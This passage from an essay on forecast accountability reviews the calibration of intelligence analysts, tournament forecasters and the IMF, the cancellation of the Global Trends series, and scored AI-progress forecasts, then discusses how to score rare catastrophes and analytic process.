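The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts were on average 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than the outcomes warranted. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones. It was also larger for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers, at 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 for less important ones. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts who must defend their work to managers and skeptical officials grow cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences. Still, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

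Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterward. Mandel and Barnes replaced each forecast *f* with

*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

and found that *a* = 2.2 worked best. This turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual rates fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. Discrimination stays the same, so the Brier score would fall to about 0.060. When they rounded the results to the nearest number on the unit's own scale, the gap was still only 4.6 points.

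Writers on AI risk should be very careful with this formula. It would turn the invented report's 10% into 0.8%, and the rounded version would turn it into zero. Mandel and Barnes chose *a* using the same forecasts they then corrected, and they advise other organizations to study their own records before copying the adjustment. The figures could also end up being corrected twice if readers have already learned to treat a cautious source's "likely" as "very likely".

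### The forecasts nobody could score

The 1,514 forecasts were about two-thirds of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the reports. Mandel and Barnes left out 372 because the analysts had attached no number to them and had used words such as "could" or "might". They left out another 381, usually because the forecasts were too imprecise for the experts to tell whether they had come true, and 48 more for other reasons.

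The missing forecasts probably don't explain the good result. When Mandel and Barnes counted ambiguous outcomes as partly true, partly false or unknown, the score rose to 0.090. When they treated "could" and "might" as 50%, it rose to 0.097, though this method scores vague wording generously.

A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and found 1,609 (44%) impossible to code. The rest were again underconfident but showed very good calibration and discrimination. The follow-up gives two reasons to doubt that easy topics explain the results. The headline judgments were as accurate as the others, and forecasts at 5% or below or at 95% or above, which should have been the easy ones, discriminated less well than those in between.

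The coders in that study translated words such as "likely" into the numbers the analysts were supposed to mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reanalyzed the Canadian data and found that the forecasts become substantially less accurate if readers interpret the words for themselves. A report that scores very well on the probabilities its writers intended can therefore score poorly on the ones its readers infer.

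*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* came closer to measuring the second score. The researchers asked readers what probabilities some intelligence reports implied and compared the answers with those of a prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened, and reading the reports did not make the readers more accurate on average. Part of that gap may have arisen because traders could express any percentage, while the report writers had to use words.

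### Tetlock's experts and the tournament

The Canadian results look very different from those in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts. Tetlock's summary of his main findings, in Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, is that many pundits could hardly beat chance, were overconfident and resisted changing their minds. According to Mandel and Barnes, even the best group's forecasts accounted for only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadians' forecasts.

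Accountability may explain some of the difference. Tetlock's experts knew that their answers would stay anonymous, while the analysts had to defend theirs in person and usually consulted colleagues first. The questions also differed. An analyst mostly chooses what to forecast, whereas a researcher can ask about whatever is hard to predict, so the two scores alone don't show how much better the analysts were.

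The Good Judgment Project's sponsor kept the questions hard by avoiding events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

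Although this average is nearly perfect, the volunteers were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they were 95% sure. The extreme forecasts did worst soon after a question opened. Ratings close to zero in a risk report may also be overconfident, since being certain that an event won't happen is the same kind of forecast.

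The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The table shows by how many percentage points their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Volunteers received regular scores, but those with three years of practice were about as well calibrated as those with one. Their ratings of their own expertise on a question were also not strongly related to their accuracy. Publishing a scorecard therefore won't automatically improve a report, because someone still has to find out what went wrong and change it.

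The correction also has to go in the right direction. Mandel and Tetlock complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that analysts' training focuses on overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. Such training would probably have made the Canadian unit's calibration worse. A new team writing about AI can't know whether it is overconfident or underconfident until it has scored some of its own judgments.

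### Recessions the IMF missed

The International Monetary Fund publishes its *World Economic Outlook* every April and October, with growth forecasts for most countries. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) checked these forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a year, which happened 153 times. The last column is calculated from their counts.

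| When the IMF made the forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Recession forecasts that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 147 | 14 | 30% |
| October of the year before | 136 | 11 | 61% |
| April of the same year | 72 | 24 | 77% |
| October of the same year | 40 | 27 | 81% |

Private forecasters did about as badly. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reports a larger count by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that the IMF had predicted only four of 469 downturns by the spring of the year before each one.

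This is a poor record of warning, but it doesn't prove poor calibration. The IMF's figures in these studies are central forecasts of growth, without a probability of recession. Countries were in recession in about 12% of the years. An economist who saw a 30% chance of recession, more than twice the usual rate, could still sensibly make 2% growth the central forecast. If the IMF had also published probabilities of recession, someone could have checked whether its warnings were reliable. An AI report that describes only the most likely path will likewise miss nearly every sudden jump, and nobody will be able to tell whether its writers saw the jump as a serious risk.

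The size of the errors is harder to excuse. In April of the year before a recession, the IMF overestimated growth by an average of nearly 6 percentage points. An and colleagues found that forecasters noticed trouble coming and repeatedly cut their growth forecasts, but by too little each time, much as Nordhaus had described. Forecasters also underestimated booms, so optimism alone can't explain the errors.

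Average bias would have hidden most of this. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17*, found little bias in short-term forecasts, but forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. A team that is slightly too pessimistic in ordinary years and far too optimistic before a crash can have an average error close to zero. Risk reports should therefore give a separate score for the periods that mattered most.

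The errors may also depend on who has a stake in the answer. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that short-term forecasts for countries borrowing from the IMF were mostly unbiased, but tended to be optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans. An AI developer that rates its own models could check for a similar bias by comparing its errors on its flagship models with those on its other models.

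The evidence on how the IMF revises is less settled. Using data on more than 150 countries and more than ten economic variables, Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025) found in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* that the IMF's forecasts overreact to news, though less to bad news. That seems to contradict the slow revisions before recessions, but both could be true of different variables or periods. One study is therefore not enough reason for a team to adopt a general rule such as "revise more".

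### The rise and end of *Global Trends*

Long-range outlooks are harder to score. From 1997 the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* every four years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), quoting an article by Michael Horowitz and Tetlock, says the first edition predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. The prediction was correct, but it was unusually easy to check. Horowitz and Tetlock note that most experts barely beat chance even when forecasting five years ahead.

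Before the fifth edition, the National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review the first four. The council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarizes their findings. The reviewers thought the council had foreseen the direction of major changes, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but had tended to underestimate their speed. They also wanted more attention to crises and to America's role. James Wirtz and Roger George later found several analytical biases in the 2008 edition's forecasts, according to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022).

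The National Intelligence Council's summary has no probabilities or count of hits and misses, so a reader can't tell how strong the tendency to underestimate speed was. A forecast of "China up" would have been right whether China's economy doubled or grew tenfold. Still, the finding gave the next authors something specific to fix, which a single average score would not have done. In the seventh edition of *Global Trends*, the council said its goal was not to offer a specific prediction. Scenarios without probabilities can help officials prepare, but they leave even less to score.

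There was no eighth edition. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) describes a reorganization that Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 and that would cut her office to about 1,300 staff. The reorganization abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said that Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the next edition and found that it violated professional analytic standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials instead attributed the decision to the material on climate change, which they said had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

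The fact sheet doesn't identify the passages or the standards they broke, so outsiders can't judge the charge. It also doesn't mention how accurate earlier editions were. The 2012 edition forecast that by 2030 Islamist terrorism would mostly be over and the world's middle class would triple, according to The Washington Times (2012). Those forecasts can soon be scored, but the group best placed to score them no longer exists. Publishers can guard against this by depositing a series' judgments, definitions and probabilities with a university or another outside body at publication.

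Some publishers grade their own forecasts. Stratfor's *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) assesses what the firm got right and wrong in its outlook for the year. An assessment by the firm's own staff is much better than publishing no assessment, but the Canadian unit's use of outside experts is a better model, especially for forecasts whose wording is open to dispute.

### Forecasts about AI

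Few forecasts of AI progress have been scored, and most of the errors were underestimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

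The institute's more recent panel also seems to have expected too little progress. Before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon close to the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026. By contrast, *AI 2027* at first predicted too much. The team graded the scenario early in 2026 and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their August model that year erred the other way, giving little chance to the speedup in AI research that METR's November estimate implied.

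Most forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, while those who already expected very fast progress sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the questions all depend on the pace of the same technology, and people talk more about forecasts that failed dramatically.

Recurring reports should keep separate scores for capabilities, actual harms and government responses, because the right correction for one may be wrong for the others. For example, a forecaster can underestimate how well AI will do mathematics and overestimate how many people will use it for crime. Raising every AI risk estimate to compensate for the first error would make the second worse.

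### Catastrophes that never resolve

The invented report's second judgment gives roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident with more than 10,000 deaths. If no such incident occurs, the judgment scores 0.00000001, and a rival forecast of 1 in 100 would score 0.0001. Both scores look nearly perfect, even though the rival's probability is a hundred times higher.

Waiting doesn't solve this. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1% in every half-year, a half-yearly report would have to go about 300 editions, or 150 years, without one before such a long run became less than 5% probable. If a catastrophe did happen, the scorecard would come too late to help the people killed.

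The writers can instead pool many unrelated judgments about smaller harms. Suppose they give each of 200 events a 1% chance. If the estimates are right, about two of the events should happen, and the chance of six or more is less than 2%. If six did happen, readers would have good reason to distrust the team's other very low figures. The writers can also score individual steps in their argument. Their 1 in 10,000 depends partly on a 1 in 10 chance that some agent makes a serious attempt at mass harm before the deadline, which they can test if they define "serious". These checks can show that a team generally underestimates rare events, but they can't verify the final figure.

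### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. In 1955 US analysts suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. It stayed on a moderate course, which the agencies later attributed partly to American economic aid. Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* raises this problem in a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock and suggests that accuracy may be the wrong measure for long-range forecasts.

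An ordinary forecast should already allow for the chance that somebody will respond. Suppose writers think a certain attack has a 30% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they adopt new rules, and that the two cases are equally likely. Their forecast should be 20%. If attacks they rate at 20% hardly ever happen, the writers are either underestimating how strongly people respond or overestimating the danger.

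To find out which, the writers should print the 30% and the 10% as well. In the tournament, 72 of the 344 questions similarly asked for forecasts under two different conditions, and Moore and colleagues could score only the forecasts for the condition that came about. If governments adopt the rules, the writers can score their 10% but not their 30%. They can't claim that their warning prevented an attack merely because none occurred. Their record on similar threats that governments ignored would be better evidence.

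### Grading the process

When outcomes can't settle a judgment, reviewers can still grade the analysis behind it. Reviewers at US intelligence agencies check reports against standards like those in Directive 203, such as whether analysts explained their uncertainty and considered alternatives. The agencies also hold postmortems after notorious failures. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2014) that neither practice shows how accurate the agencies' estimates generally are. A well-argued report can be wrong, and postmortems tend to examine only famous mistakes.

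The grades may also be inconsistent. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether raters could apply the US standards reliably. Single raters did poorly, and reliable grades required a group of at least three, according to the summary in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*.

Averaging works because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If two raters' grades have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate panels with *k* raters each should have a correlation of

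*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4, panels of three would reach 0.67 and panels of five 0.77. The formula assumes that the raters work independently. Colleagues who share political views or an employer may agree closely and all be wrong. This is another reason to distrust the unpublished review that ended *Global Trends*, regardless of the draft's quality.

Process grades are most useful for judgments such as the 1 in 10,000 estimate, where a panel could check whether the writers allowed for a mistake in their own argument and whether they counted the same evidence twice. But the writers should first test the grades on judgments that do resolve. If well-graded judgments have no better Brier scores than badly graded ones, there is little reason to trust the panel's grades for judgments about catastrophes.
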